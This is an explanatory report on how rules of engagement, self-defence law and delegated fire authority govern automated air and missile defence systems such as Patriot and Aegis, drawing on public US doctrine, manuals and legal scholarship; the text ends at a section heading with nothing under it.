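# Rules of engagement and self-defence authority in automated air and missile defence

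## From radar track to missile launch: who and what decides

Air and missile defence means finding aircraft, missiles and drones by radar and destroying them before they reach their targets. The American systems Patriot and Aegis matter most here. Patriot is a mobile, land-based US Army missile system, and Aegis is the radar and fire-control system on many US Navy warships. Both can track an object, estimate what it is and fire at it with little or no human action. Whether they may do so depends on rules of engagement (ROE), the orders that state when, against what and on whose authority a force may use its weapons. Commanders write these orders beforehand, and a crew may have to apply them within seconds. If the crew or the software makes a mistake, the missile may hit a friendly fighter or an airliner.

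### The crew and the commands above it

The battery is the unit that fires. A Patriot battery has one radar, several launchers and an engagement control station. The station is a truck-mounted cabin and the battery's only manned post during an air battle. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three: a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications operator. The officer and the assistant work directly with the automated system.

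A battalion coordinates several batteries from a similar cabin that has no radar of its own. The cabin's computers merge the batteries' tracks into one picture. If two batteries identify the same aircraft differently, the crew, under a tactical director, resolves the conflict. The crew can also order a particular battery to fire.

The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Techniques* (2016) describes the chain of command above the battalion, which runs through a brigade and then across the services. The area air defence commander, usually the commander of the air forces, is responsible for air defence across the whole area of operations. That officer may divide the area into regions, and a regional commander may delegate the authority to identify and engage threats to the brigade. The regional commander directs the fight through a control and reporting centre, a command post that fuses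 radar pictures and intelligence. Its staff may control the fire of army units through a specialist, the air defence artillery fire control officer. A soldier at a Patriot console may therefore need approval from an airman several levels up. Other states that operate Patriot have their own chains of command.

A warship's crew assesses threats and directs the ship's weapons from the combat information centre. The tactical action officer on watch there is responsible for the weapons when the commanding officer is absent, according to *Detect to Engage Sequence*, a US Navy training text. In its practice scenario, an alarm at two in the morning signals a possible threat. The contact keeps approaching, and the ship's radar determines its course, speed and height. Then the aircraft's own radar stops sweeping and locks on to a single target, a sign that it is about to launch a missile. Although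 nobody has fired at the ship yet, the officer concludes that the aircraft has shown hostile intent (the threat of imminent use of force) and prepares to defend the ship.

### Following one track

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual cleared for release in 1994, describes the steps inside Patriot in detail. The software it describes and the figures it gives are long out of date, but the broad order of events still matches the outline in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot, on and off, since the late 1970s.

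The 1987 crew set two modes separately. The identification mode determined whether the software or an operator labelled each track as friend or enemy, and the engagement mode determined which of them started the launch. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the system recommends an engagement and fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires at tracks that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. A crew could therefore require an operator to approve each launch but have that operator rely on the software's label. The Army preferred automatic identification, even where a higher headquarters held the authority to identify.

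**Detection.** The radar searches its sector under software control. Once it has a stable track, the battery reports it to the battalion, where the computer compares it with tracks from other units and sends back any identity already on file. Operators can narrow the search or drop a track, though the Army advised against narrowing because the radar might then detect targets late or miss them. The engagement mode doesn't affect this stage.

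**Classification** determines what kind of object the radar has detected. In Hawley's outline, the radar detects and classifies the object, and people add outside information and context. The 1987 manual was concerned with aircraft, and one task it left to the operator was comparing two traces on a screen to tell an ordinary track from one distorted by a type of jammer. Classification mattered more once upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, since the rules and the firing mode may differ between a missile and an aircraft. A friendly aircraft misclassified as a missile can lose protections designed for aircraft. In 2003, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar emissions.

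**Identification.** In the automatic identification mode of 1987, the software scored each track and recalculated the score every few seconds. A track gained points for friendly signs, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and lost them for hostile ones, such as entering a prohibited area or jamming. Speed also affected the score. Crews could not change the value of each sign, but they could choose among three sets of values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. A track with a low enough score was labelled "hostile", and one with too few points either way stayed "unknown". Operators could overrule most of these labels by hand, and in the manual identification mode they had to assign all but one of them.

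That exception came from identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A valid reply in Mode 4, an encrypted military mode, gave the track the label "true friend". Operators could revoke that label but not assign it.

IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, because an enemy is not the only aircraft that will fail to give a valid reply. Airliners have no Mode 4 equipment, and a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed or carry the wrong code. The exchange itself may also fail. The 1987 battalion crew received one alert for a garbled reply and another when an interrogation they had requested was still incomplete after four seconds. The Army also warned that the software might label a track unknown or hostile even though it had answered in Mode 3, which civil aircraft use, and that an officer might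 then have to relabel it as a friend by hand. The public manual does not show how much a missing reply counted against a track, because the Army kept the point values in a classified volume.

**The decision to engage.** The software now works out whether a shot is allowed and how urgent it is. In 1987 it never put a friend forward for engagement. It put an unknown forward for automatic fire only under the loosest weapons control status, the standing order on how sure a unit must be before it fires. It then checked whether the track threatened anything on the battery's list of defended places, and calculated how long the crew could still wait:

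time to last launch = time until the target reaches the defended place − flight time of the interceptor

The system calculated how many seconds were left to launch a missile that could still meet the target by the edge of the defended place. The crew received an alert the first time this figure dropped below ten seconds. The system cancelled the engagement if the time left was shorter than the time the battery needed before it could guide another missile, for example if the target had eight seconds left and the battery needed ten. The battery itself counted as a defended place only if somebody had entered it on the list of defended places.

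In both engagement modes, the software ranked the eligible tracks in a queue and reassessed them every second. In semi-automatic mode, an operator then had to select the target and press the engage switch. In automatic mode, a countdown ran and the system fired when it ended. Before the battle, somebody set a minimum time, from 0 to 30 seconds, that each target had to stay in the queue so that an operator could review it. A setting of zero removed this guaranteed review time. If the operator froze or was looking at another track, the system would not fire in semi-automatic mode but would in automatic mode.

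Accounts differ on which mode was normal in those years. In 1987 the U.S. Army called automatic the preferred mode because it expected future battles to be intense. Hawley recalls that when Patriot first reached units in 1984, the guidance was to keep it out of automatic mode. Early studies he took part in had found its engagement logic too "brittle" (unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations) for use against aircraft. Both accounts may be right if the guidance changed between 1984 and 1987.

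**Launch.** Just before firing, the 1987 software checked for a late change of identity or an order to hold, and sent one more IFF interrogation. A valid Mode 4 reply cancelled the engagement, and a valid reply in one of the ordinary modes put it on hold. If the IFF equipment was out of action, the system skipped this last safeguard and went ahead with the launch.

After launch, an operator can still abort the engagement by destroying the missile in flight. The 1987 missile depended on the ground radar for guidance all the way to the target, so one way to stop it was to switch the radar off. Doing so destroyed every missile the battery had in the air and lost all its tracks. With any method, the crew has to notice the mistake while the missile is in flight, using the same screens and labels that led to the launch.

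### Why some threats leave less time than others

The time available depends on how far away the radar first detects an object and how fast the object is moving. What the crew must find out in that time also varies.

Ballistic missiles are the hardest case for human control. Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automatic fire, judges these engagements too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part in each step. He also says there is often no time to ask a higher commander for permission. A person therefore contributes mostly by choosing the mode and settings beforehand, and possibly by vetoing an engagement once the attack begins.

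An anti-radiation missile targets the battery itself, which puts a different kind of pressure on the crew. Switching the radar off may deprive the missile of its signal, but in the 1987 system it also destroyed the battery's own missiles in flight. Patriot units of that period also placed decoys 400 to 600 metres from the radar to protect it. Firing at an anti-radiation missile counts as self-defence, so a crew may be entitled to fire without asking anyone, which makes it especially dangerous to misclassify something else as one.

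Crews usually have more time with aircraft. They can repeat the IFF query, consult the battalion or watch what the pilot does next. They need that time because the radar track of an aircraft on a worrying course may look much the same whether it is an attacker, a returning friendly aircraft or an airliner.

Drones are hard to place on this scale. A slow drone takes longer to arrive, but terrain can hide low-flying objects from ground-based sensors, as the U.S. Army (2020) notes in its field manual on air and missile defence. Late detection can use up the extra time that low speed would have given. The Army also aims to prevent enemy surveillance from the air, so a drone may be a target even when it is not about to strike anything.

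Operators also tend to wait a long time before they have to make a quick decision. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Law, rules, doctrine and settings

Four things bear on a launch, and people often confuse them. The first is the law, which includes the law of war, national law and sometimes the law of the host country. In its 2020 manual, the U.S. Army requires soldiers to obey both the law of war and the ROE, which are separate duties. A lawful shot can still break the ROE, because commanders may allow less than the law does. After Patriot's second friendly-fire shootdown in 2003, for example, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, as Hawley recounts,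 though the law had not changed.

Firing doctrine is how an army teaches its crews to fight. It includes the instruction to take targets in queue order and the preference for automatic identification. It covers how crews should use a permission to fire but does not grant that permission.

Software settings are the values and switch positions in use on the day, including the chosen set of points, the boundaries of prohibited areas and the seconds allowed for review. The U.S. Army wrote in 1987 that Patriot's software applied firing doctrine through values entered beforehand. The ROE must also be translated into such values if an automatic mode is to respect them, and the translation is imperfect. Hostile intent is a judgement about what someone is about to do, whereas the 1987 software added up location, speed, radio replies and jamming. An airliner that strays into a prohibited area with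 a faulty transponder could therefore get a bad score even though nobody aboard intends harm. An operator has a chance to notice the difference in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system follows the settings in place of the rules unless somebody intervenes in time.

What do the rules permit, especially in self-defence, which can entitle a battery to fire even outside its assigned airspace? Who holds the authority to fire, and how does it pass down to a crew or an automatic mode? Is each arrangement more likely to lead to shooting down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, or to letting a real attack through?

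## What the standing rules of engagement say about self-defence

The Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE) set the basic limits of self-defence for American forces. They apply at all times, and commanders can add further rules for a particular mission or region. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issued the current version in June 2005 as instruction CJCSI 3121.01B. Much of it is secret, but the US Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy of about 140 pages after a freedom-of-information request. It gives the main definitions in full, because staffs need to share them when they work out common rules with allies, but much of the detail on air defence is redacted.

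The instruction is old but apparently still in force. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), a Military.com article from March 2026, still describes it as the backbone of American practice. The article appeared after Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, spoke of "stupid rules of engagement". The instruction covers air defence missions at home as well as operations abroad, so a battery guarding an American city would normally use the same definitions as one in the Gulf.

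### Hostile act, hostile intent and "imminent"

Under the SROE, a unit may use force in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the authorities have designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of them. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, that would stop US forces from carrying out their mission.

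A missile already on its way to a ship is a hostile act. An aircraft that has not yet fired is harder to judge, and the decision depends on whether an attack is "imminent". The US standing rules of engagement define the word broadly, stating that it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". People at any level may decide whether an attack is imminent, including the officer in a Patriot cabin, but they must weigh all the facts known to US forces at the time.

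Older standards for self-defence are much stricter than the SROE. In 1837 British troops burned the *Caroline*, a steamer on the American side of the Niagara River that had carried Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Charles Trumbull, in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* (2012), describes the case and quotes a newer definition by Dale Stephens, under which acts "immediately preparatory" to an attack show hostile intent. A crew following either standard would have to wait longer before firing than the SROE require.

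Even a wide meaning has limits. Trumbull, a State Department lawyer, imagines troops who learn that the people behind several earlier attacks are meeting in an abandoned warehouse. Nothing suggests that these people are about to attack again, so he concludes that the troops probably couldn't claim self-defence if they bombed the building. Likewise, an air-defence crew would need some reason beyond an aircraft's past attacks to think that it will use force.

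The test also depends on what people knew, not on the outcome. A crew that shoots down a friendly jet may have stayed within the rules if the facts available to it indicated an attack. The phrase "known to US forces" does not specify whose knowledge counts. A battalion may know that an aircraft is friendly while a battery cut off from its headquarters' data or orders does not.

A unit with grounds for self-defence must still respect necessity and proportionality. Necessity exists when there is a hostile act or hostile intent, and ends when that act or intent ends. A bomber that has dropped its load and turned for home, and no longer threatens anyone, cannot be attacked in self-defence, although in a war it may be a lawful target for other reasons.

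In self-defence, proportionality means using enough force to respond decisively, but no more than that requires. The response may be heavier than the attack, so a battery may fire a large interceptor at a small drone. The law of war uses the same word for a different test, which weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. The standing rules warn against confusing the two, and US forces in an armed conflict must respect both.

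The SROE also call for de-escalation. When time and circumstances permit, US forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the US Army's handbook for its military lawyers, adds that forces should attempt de-escalation but don't have to. For air defenders, a warning can work against a crewed aircraft, because a ship can radio the pilot and the pilot can turn back, but it can't work against a ballistic missile in flight.

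### A duty as well as a right

Under the SROE, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. Individual service members may defend themselves unless their commander directs otherwise, because the SROE treat self-defence by members acting as part of a unit as part of the unit's defence. According to the Army's handbook, the 2005 revision merged the definitions of unit and individual self-defence to make clear that individual self-defence is not absolute. An assistant in a Patriot cabin who believes that the battery is under attack therefore has no individual right to press the engage switch after the officer in charge has ordered the crew to hold fire.

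The duty also covers other US forces "in the vicinity". The public text gives no distance, which matters when a unit's weapons reach far beyond its own perimeter. The duty does not automatically cover allies. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise collective self-defence, the SROE's term for US forces defending foreign troops.

The rules make self-defence a duty because a commander is responsible for the lives of everyone in the unit and can't decline to protect them as a private person might decline to fight back. The drafters also wanted rules and training that would prevent hesitation. When a track is doubtful, the duty pushes commanders towards firing, because a captain who holds fire against a real attacker has failed in it, while one who fires at a harmless aircraft, on facts that looked threatening at the time, may have broken no rule.

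The duty to defend the unit begins only when there is a hostile act or hostile intent, and being unsure whether either exists does not trigger it. The duty also does not always require shooting, since a ship can turn away, jam a radar or call the pilot again.

The word "always" is also hard to reconcile with the Air Force's 2003 order that stopped Patriot batteries from firing even in self-defence. The 2000 edition of the SROE, then in force, already described unit self-defence as a right and an obligation. Perhaps the higher commander treated the batteries as parts of one larger unit and decided how the whole would defend itself. The SROE apply that logic to individuals, but the public text does not extend it to batteries. Or the order may have gone further than the rules allowed. Either way, a crew can't learn from the SROE alone what it may do on a given day.

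### Permissive by design

The SROE cover the use of weapons to accomplish missions, such as keeping enemy aircraft out of a region, as well as self-defence. For missions, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or it needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of US forces in a whole region). The drafters wanted commanders to have as much flexibility as possible in unforeseen situations. For most land missions at home, however, forces need the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic that the rules do not already allow.

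Commanders adjust the default with supplemental measures, which are numbered permissions and limits. Measures 001 to 099 need the Secretary's approval. Combatant commanders control 100 to 199, and subordinate commanders may use those from 200 upwards unless a superior withholds them. According to the Army's handbook, measures below 200 generally permit something that is otherwise prohibited, while those from 200 upwards all restrict something that is otherwise allowed.

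In a training example in the SROE, two friendly countries, Purple and Yellow, are fighting over their border, and the regional command wants to stay out of it. It sends its forces a message with the measure's number, 257, and the words "50 NM", which keeps them at least fifty nautical miles from both coasts. When the fighting stops, another message lifts the limit. Neither a measure's number nor its meaning is classified on its own, but the two together are confidential.

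The menu for subordinate commanders has a heading for air defence measures, but the censors removed every entry under it. Judging by the handbook, these measures would restrict fire. For example, one might forbid engagements beyond a certain range without visual identification, but the released copy does not show whether any does.

Supplemental measures do not limit a commander's right to defend the unit. A crew that sees a hostile act or hostile intent may therefore fire in self-defence even when the mission rules forbid the shot. Tighter mission rules protect friendly aircraft only as far as crews distinguish self-defence from firing under the mission rules, and the Army's handbook warns its lawyers that this distinction is not always clear.

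### Conduct and status

A unit acting in self-defence fires in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. But once a US authority with the power to do so has declared a force hostile, US units may engage it on identification alone. The Army's handbook describes this as a shift in the basis for firing, from the target's conduct to its status. The main exceptions are people who have surrendered or are too sick or wounded to fight. The part of the SROE that sets out who may declare a force hostile is redacted, but the handbook describes that authority as limited.

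The shift from judging conduct to judging status changes which mistakes are likely. A crew judging conduct may misread an innocent pilot who does something alarming, such as bringing a damaged fighter in low and fast because it needs a runway. When the crew judges status, the flight path matters much less and the aircraft's identity matters much more, but air defenders often don't know the identity because IFF can't confirm an enemy. If somebody wrongly labels an aircraft as part of the declared force, its peaceful behaviour no longer protects it under these rules.

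The right of self-defence still applies after a force has been declared hostile. During a war, a battery may fire at one track because it belongs to the enemy's air force and at the next because it appears to be attacking, even though nobody knows whose it is. An investigator checking whether the crew followed the rules first has to establish on which basis it fired.

### Before firing at an aircraft

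The SROE's separate enclosure on air operations is written for fighter pilots, and some of it is of little use to a missile crew. For example, a pilot should, when feasible, fly up to an unidentified aircraft and look at it, taking care not to startle the people on board. A Patriot battery can't do this, though a higher headquarters might send a fighter to do it. Other instructions apply more easily to missile crews. US forces should identify any unknown object near defended airspace by whatever means they have, including radio calls, flight plans, electronic interrogation and analysis of its track.

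The enclosure also lists factors to consider before using force in self-defence against an airborne object:

- difficulty in identifying it, by eye or electronically
- the presence of civilian aircraft, which have special protection under international law
- the need to give defectors safe passage
- the chance that the aircraft is in distress or that its crew does not know where it is
- whether it is an aircraft or a drone
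- the chance that hijackers control it, or that nobody does

Nearly all of these factors are reasons to doubt that a track that looks threatening is a threat. A defector, for instance, may fly an enemy fighter straight at a base, ignore every procedure, and still mean no harm. The list is open-ended and does not rank or weight the factors. A commander should consider distress, but the rules don't specify how much evidence of it should outweigh a closing speed. The rules refer to a separate instruction, CJCSI 3610.01, for hijacked and derelict aircraft.

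The redactions begin where the enclosure becomes specific. The released copy has a heading for signs of hostile intent in airborne objects, with nothing under it. In the naval enclosure, a sentence about how "missile capable aircraft" may display hostile intent breaks off partway through. Two further redactions remove the conditions under which aircrews may engage and those under which area air defence commanders may direct fire. The last is probably the most important for Patriot, because such a commander often decides whether a battery may shoot.

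In the Navy's training scenario, a radar lock counts as hostile intent, which hints at what the classified lists contain. Even a full list would not settle what counts as hostile intent, since the drafters state that no list of actions can define it in every case and leave it to the commander's best judgement. That also bears on whether a machine can identify hostile intent at all. The point values in Patriot's 1987 software are classified too, so outsiders can't compare how the software and the rules weigh signs of hostility.

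### Three tracks

Suppose a fast object is descending towards a Patriot battery and does not answer IFF. If it is a missile aimed at the battery, a hostile act has already occurred, the battery commander has a duty to defend the unit, and a warning would be pointless. If it is a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, there is no hostile act or hostile intent. The crew can't tell which it is from the missing reply, and the SROE treat electronic identification problems as something to weigh before firing, not as proof that the object is hostile. Whether self-defence applies therefore depends on how the crew or the software classifies the object, and the definitions of self-defence include no test for that. A crew can apply them just as readily to a wrong classification, such as the one Patriot's software gave the British Tornado in 2003.

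Suppose a slow drone is twenty minutes from a base and may belong to another US unit. Since "imminent" need not mean immediate, the distance does not rule out hostile intent. But it gives the crew time to ask other units whether they have lost track of a drone, so they have a weak case for firing first. The SROE list "aircraft or drone" as a factor, but the released text does not explain whether being a drone makes firing easier or harder to justify. A mistaken shot at a drone kills nobody on board, which makes firing easier to justify, but a drone also has no pilot on board to see a signal and turn away.

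Self-defence is a weak justification for shooting down a drone that is only watching, because watching is not a use of force. A commander could argue that the drone is finding targets for an imminent attack, but would need some evidence of that attack. Without it, permission to shoot has to come from the mission rules or from a declaration that the drone's owner is hostile. The declaration makes the largest difference in this case, because the crew then needs to establish only whose drone it is.

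An airliner that drifts off its route towards a warship has committed no hostile act, and a wrong course is not by itself a threat of force. Its crew may be lost or dealing with an emergency, both of which are on the list. A hijacking would fall under the separate instruction. If the ship's officers knew it was an airliner, they would hardly ever have grounds to fire in self-defence. But in practice they have a track closing on the ship, perhaps with a garbled reply or none, so the airliner may look like the first case.

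Declaring a force hostile may remove a safeguard for an airliner, even though the declaration should not affect aircraft outside that force. A crew that has to judge conduct must check what the aircraft is doing, and a steady climb along a known air route is good evidence of innocence. When identity alone is enough to permit fire, a crew that has confidently misidentified the airliner has less reason to check.

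### Whose right is it?

Gary Corn, then an army colonel and the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (2016) that the SROE base self-defence on the wrong body of law. He writes that the self-defence rules began as Cold War guidance for warships, whose captains might have to defend the nation. The rules therefore drew on the law that determines when a state may go to war, and took the phrase "inherent right" from Article 51 of the UN Charter. The SROE now apply the same framework to small units and individual soldiers.

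One bad result, according to Corn, is that the US government's broader view of when a state may strike before it is attacked passed down to the lowest levels of the military. Another is that many service members came to believe they have a natural right to protect themselves that outranks any order to hold back. He argues that soldiers on a mission act for the state, not for themselves. Because the state gives them their weapons and the authority to use them, the rules should follow the domestic and human rights law that governs force by state officials.

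Corn's main example comes from outside air defence. In 2009 a court martial convicted First Lieutenant Michael Behenna of killing a detainee in Iraq. Behenna had taken the man into the desert for an unauthorised interrogation and pointed a pistol at his head. He claimed that he fired in self-defence when the man lunged for the weapon. An appeals court held that he had lost the right to self-defence through his own unlawful assault. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals supported his appeal to the Supreme Court, arguing that no service member in a combat zone should automatically forfeit that right. Corn thinks their position shows how far senior officers had come to see self-defence as a personal right.

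Corn makes an exception that weakens the case for applying this to missiles. He accepts that an attack on a navy ship can reasonably be treated as an attack on the nation, unlike an attempt by bandits to steal food aid from an infantry platoon. Much the same could be true when a state fires ballistic missiles at a Patriot battery. The warship's rule fits that situation well enough, but it fits less well when a militia sends a single small drone.

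Corn's point about orders applies better here. An order forbidding a battery to defend itself looks illegitimate if self-defence is a personal right, but if the state delegates that power, a superior may withhold it when the battery has become a danger to friendly aircraft. The 2003 order makes more sense under his view than under the literal text of the SROE.

There is still a good case for the present rule. According to the Army's handbook, ROE guide commanders when they can't reach a higher authority, and a crew with seconds left can't ask which branch of law applies. A single set of definitions is easier to teach than several, which the drafters give as one of their aims. Under the SROE, a commander can already limit individual self-defence, so the rules do not support the belief that a soldier may ignore an order to hold fire. Corn agrees that overly tight limits can leave units unable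 to defend themselves. His objection is stronger as legal theory than as a reason to change what a Patriot crew learns, except on the narrow question of who may order a unit not to shoot.

International lawyers also disagree about where a unit's right of self-defence comes from. Yoram Dinstein, a leading scholar of the law of war, holds that a single unit's response to an armed attack by another state differs from national self-defence only in scale. Hans Hosang derives the right mainly from national self-defence and treats it as the tactical version of a strategic right. Trumbull rejects both accounts. No treaty sets out a right of unit self-defence, but he argues that it exists as a separate right under customary international law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires or allows it.

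He points out that states themselves treat the two as separate. The 2000 edition of the SROE distinguished national self-defence from a commander's duty to defend the unit. He also cites the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, which allows a person to plead self-defence but adds that taking part in a defensive military operation is not by itself an excuse. From this he infers that soldiers have a right of self-defence as private individuals, which is close to the idea Corn wants to remove from the SROE. He and Corn agree, though, that a small unit's right should not simply be part of the nation's.

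The dispute matters because states must report acts of national self-defence to the UN Security Council. On Dinstein's account, a ship that shoots down another state's attacking drone would trigger a report. The International Court of Justice has also read Article 51 narrowly, and Trumbull does not want that reading to restrict units. He is concerned mainly with peacetime, since in war forces may already attack enemy combatants without claiming self-defence. In war, the unit's right of self-defence is needed only against attackers who are not part of the enemy's forces.

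### Where allies differ

No international body issues standing rules for everyone. The nearest thing to a common text is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which four military lawyers and officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote so that students from different countries could discuss ROE without revealing secrets. It divides self-defence into four levels: the individual, the unit, the protection of others, and the nation. The handbook is not binding, and national law decides how far each level reaches. Cole and colleagues report considerable disagreement.

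Some states, including the United States, regard unit self-defence as both a right and an obligation, while others regard it only as a right. Some allow a higher authority to limit it. In some countries ROE do not govern self-defence, and in some the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent" belong to the mission rules rather than to self-defence. Some states do not let a soldier use force in self-defence to protect another country's citizens. Cole and colleagues do not name the states, and most ROE are secret, so readers cannot learn from the handbook what a German or Japanese Patriot crew may do.

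The handbook's own model permits force in self-defence only when other ways of stopping the attack have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. The SROE call for a warning when time permits but set a less strict test. Against a ballistic missile, both lead to the same result because the crew has no less forceful option. When an aircraft is still some minutes away, the handbook's wording gives a crew more reason to keep calling the pilot.

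The handbook also reverses the American default, under which an officer may normally use a tactic that the mission rules do not mention. If the handbook's ROE do not mention an action, commanders must assume that they may not take it without permission, except in individual or unit self-defence.

These differences become dangerous when batteries from several nations defend the same airspace. If a missile is heading for an ally's base, a nearby US battery can't rely on unit self-defence unless US forces are close enough to be at risk too. Otherwise, it needs mission rules that cover the base or authorisation from Washington to defend the ally. The ally's crew may face a similar limit when a missile is heading for a US base. US forces under multinational command may follow the coalition's ROE for the mission if the Secretary of Defense orders it, but they keep their own right of self-defence.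 If the coalition's ROE conflict with that right, they refer the question up the US chain of command and follow US rules until they get an answer.

Cole and colleagues advise coalition members to negotiate over such differences rather than settle for what the most restrictive member will accept, and to tell each other about any that remain. They suggest a table summarising each partner's rules, so that a commander knows before an attack what each battery may fire at.

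## Who may order fire, and what is delegated to the battery

A crew may have good grounds to fire under the rules of engagement and still lack the authority to do it. American doctrine splits the decision into several powers, and commanders can place each of them at a different level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual for all the US services, is the main public description. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* says a newer edition came out in April 2023. The basic scheme still seems to apply, since the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (April 2025) uses the same terms.

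### Labelling a track and ordering fire

Identification authority is the power to label a track friendly, hostile or unknown. Engagement authority is the power to order fire at a particular track. The joint force commander, who leads all the US services in an operation, starts with both and normally delegates them to the area air defence commander. Different levels of command may then hold the two authorities. For example, a battalion might label tracks while a regional headquarters keeps the decision to fire.

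The Joint Chiefs of Staff also describe an intermediate power called commit authority. A headquarters with this authority may send a fighter towards an aircraft or tell a battery to track and target the aircraft, but needs further permission before anyone fires. A commander may delegate commit authority and keep engagement authority, so that a junior headquarters doesn't escalate a crisis by accident. Even when one unit holds both, the decision to fire remains a separate step.

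Identification is usually delegated to the tactical level, provided the officer there can do it in real time. The joint force commander, not that officer, approves the criteria for each identification label, including what counts as "hostile", and can change them by message during a campaign.

An aircraft can be labelled hostile without proof that it belongs to an enemy. Positive identification rests on evidence such as an IFF reply, a sighting or where the aircraft took off. Procedural identification depends on whether the pilot keeps to the routes, heights and times in the airspace plan. If the pilot breaks those rules and nobody has positively identified the aircraft, the crew may assume that it is hostile. Crews may also give one aircraft's label to others flying in formation with it, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as "guilt by association". A "hostile" symbol on a Patriot screen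 may therefore mean only that a pilot missed a corridor. A finding of hostile intent is separate, though either can lead to a launch.

Engagement authority can be held by the area air defence commander, a region, a sector, a battalion or a single battery. Who holds it can differ by type of target and change during the operation. Where there is no active air or missile conflict, the area air defence commander may be the only person allowed to authorise fire at incoming threats, and only within friendly airspace. Once hostilities are imminent or under way, the joint force commander may let regional and sector commanders authorise fire.

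Army commanders exercise command of the U.S. Army's air defence units, but control of the units' fire follows the joint commander's directives. A battery commander may therefore run the unit in every other respect but have no say over whether it shoots at a given aircraft.

Two kinds of target fall outside this chain. Authority to fire the ground-based interceptors that protect the United States from long-range ballistic missiles originates with the President. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), the ground commander, not the area air defence commander, is responsible for stopping rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

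### Weapons free, tight and hold

The weapons control status sets how sure a unit must be before it fires. The area air defence commander chooses among three and may delegate the choice:

- **Weapons free:** units may fire at any target that nobody has positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** units may fire only at targets identified as hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this the normal status.
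- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.

An unknown track is therefore a possible target under weapons free, but under weapons tight it cannot be engaged until someone relabels it as hostile. This gives whoever holds identification authority a great deal of influence under weapons tight, because a launch depends on the label. The ROE apply in every status, so weapons free does not allow a crew to shoot down what it knows to be an airliner.

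Several weapons control statuses can apply at once. A commander may set one for ballistic missiles and a stricter one for aircraft, or declare a weapons free zone around an important government site while everywhere else stays at tight or hold. US forces generally announce changes by voice or text chat, not over the data link that carries the tracks, so a crew could be working from an outdated status even when its tracks are current.

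Air defence warnings are easy to confuse with the weapons control status. White means an attack is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or in progress. A red warning may prompt a commander to loosen the status, but it should not trigger any particular action automatically, and it does not give a crew any new permission to fire.

Fire control orders are given during the battle. "Engage" directs or authorises a unit to fire at a named target. "Cease engagement" stops further firing at that target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing immediately and, if the equipment allows it, to stop missiles in flight from hitting the target. It can be confused with "weapons hold", a standing status under which a unit may still fire in self-defence.

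### Centralised control, decentralised control and the cut-off battery

Under centralised control, a battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track. This lowers the chance of hitting a friendly aircraft but delays firing. Under decentralised control, the battery engages whatever the rules of engagement and the weapons control status allow. The headquarters monitors and steps in only when necessary, for example to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two batteries firing at the same target.

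The Joint Chiefs of Staff call decentralised control the normal mode for air and missile defence, but they say centralised control is normal for engaging aircraft. This probably means that batteries generally work under supervision but ask permission before engaging aircraft.

A battery that has lost all communication with its headquarters, including voice, data and text chat, is in "autonomous operation", a military term unrelated to autonomous weapons. The battery's commander takes full responsibility for its weapons and for engaging hostile targets, but must stay within the existing ROE, the last weapons control status and any earlier directives. The decision to fire moves down to the battery, but the conditions for firing do not loosen, so a battery that was under weapons tight when it lost contact remains under weapons tight.

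The definition requires the loss of *all* communications, so a battery that has lost its data link but still has a working radio is not cut off. It can still ask by voice for permission to fire, and must do so under centralised control.

Authority to identify targets is less clear. A cut-off crew under weapons tight may fire at hostile tracks, but if a higher headquarters used to assign that label, someone must have decided beforehand whether the crew may now do so itself. The public manual has no general rule for this. It directs planners to set conditions in advance for "automatic permissions" and for transferring functions between headquarters, and to write procedures for bringing home friendly aircraft that cannot identify themselves. Those procedures matter most when the battery cannot contact anyone to ask. The air defence artillery fire control officer, the Army specialist at the regional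 headquarters, is supposed to know what a cut-off battery will do and how the ROE limit it. With that knowledge, the headquarters could at least route friendly aircraft around a battery it can no longer reach.

### The same track under each arrangement

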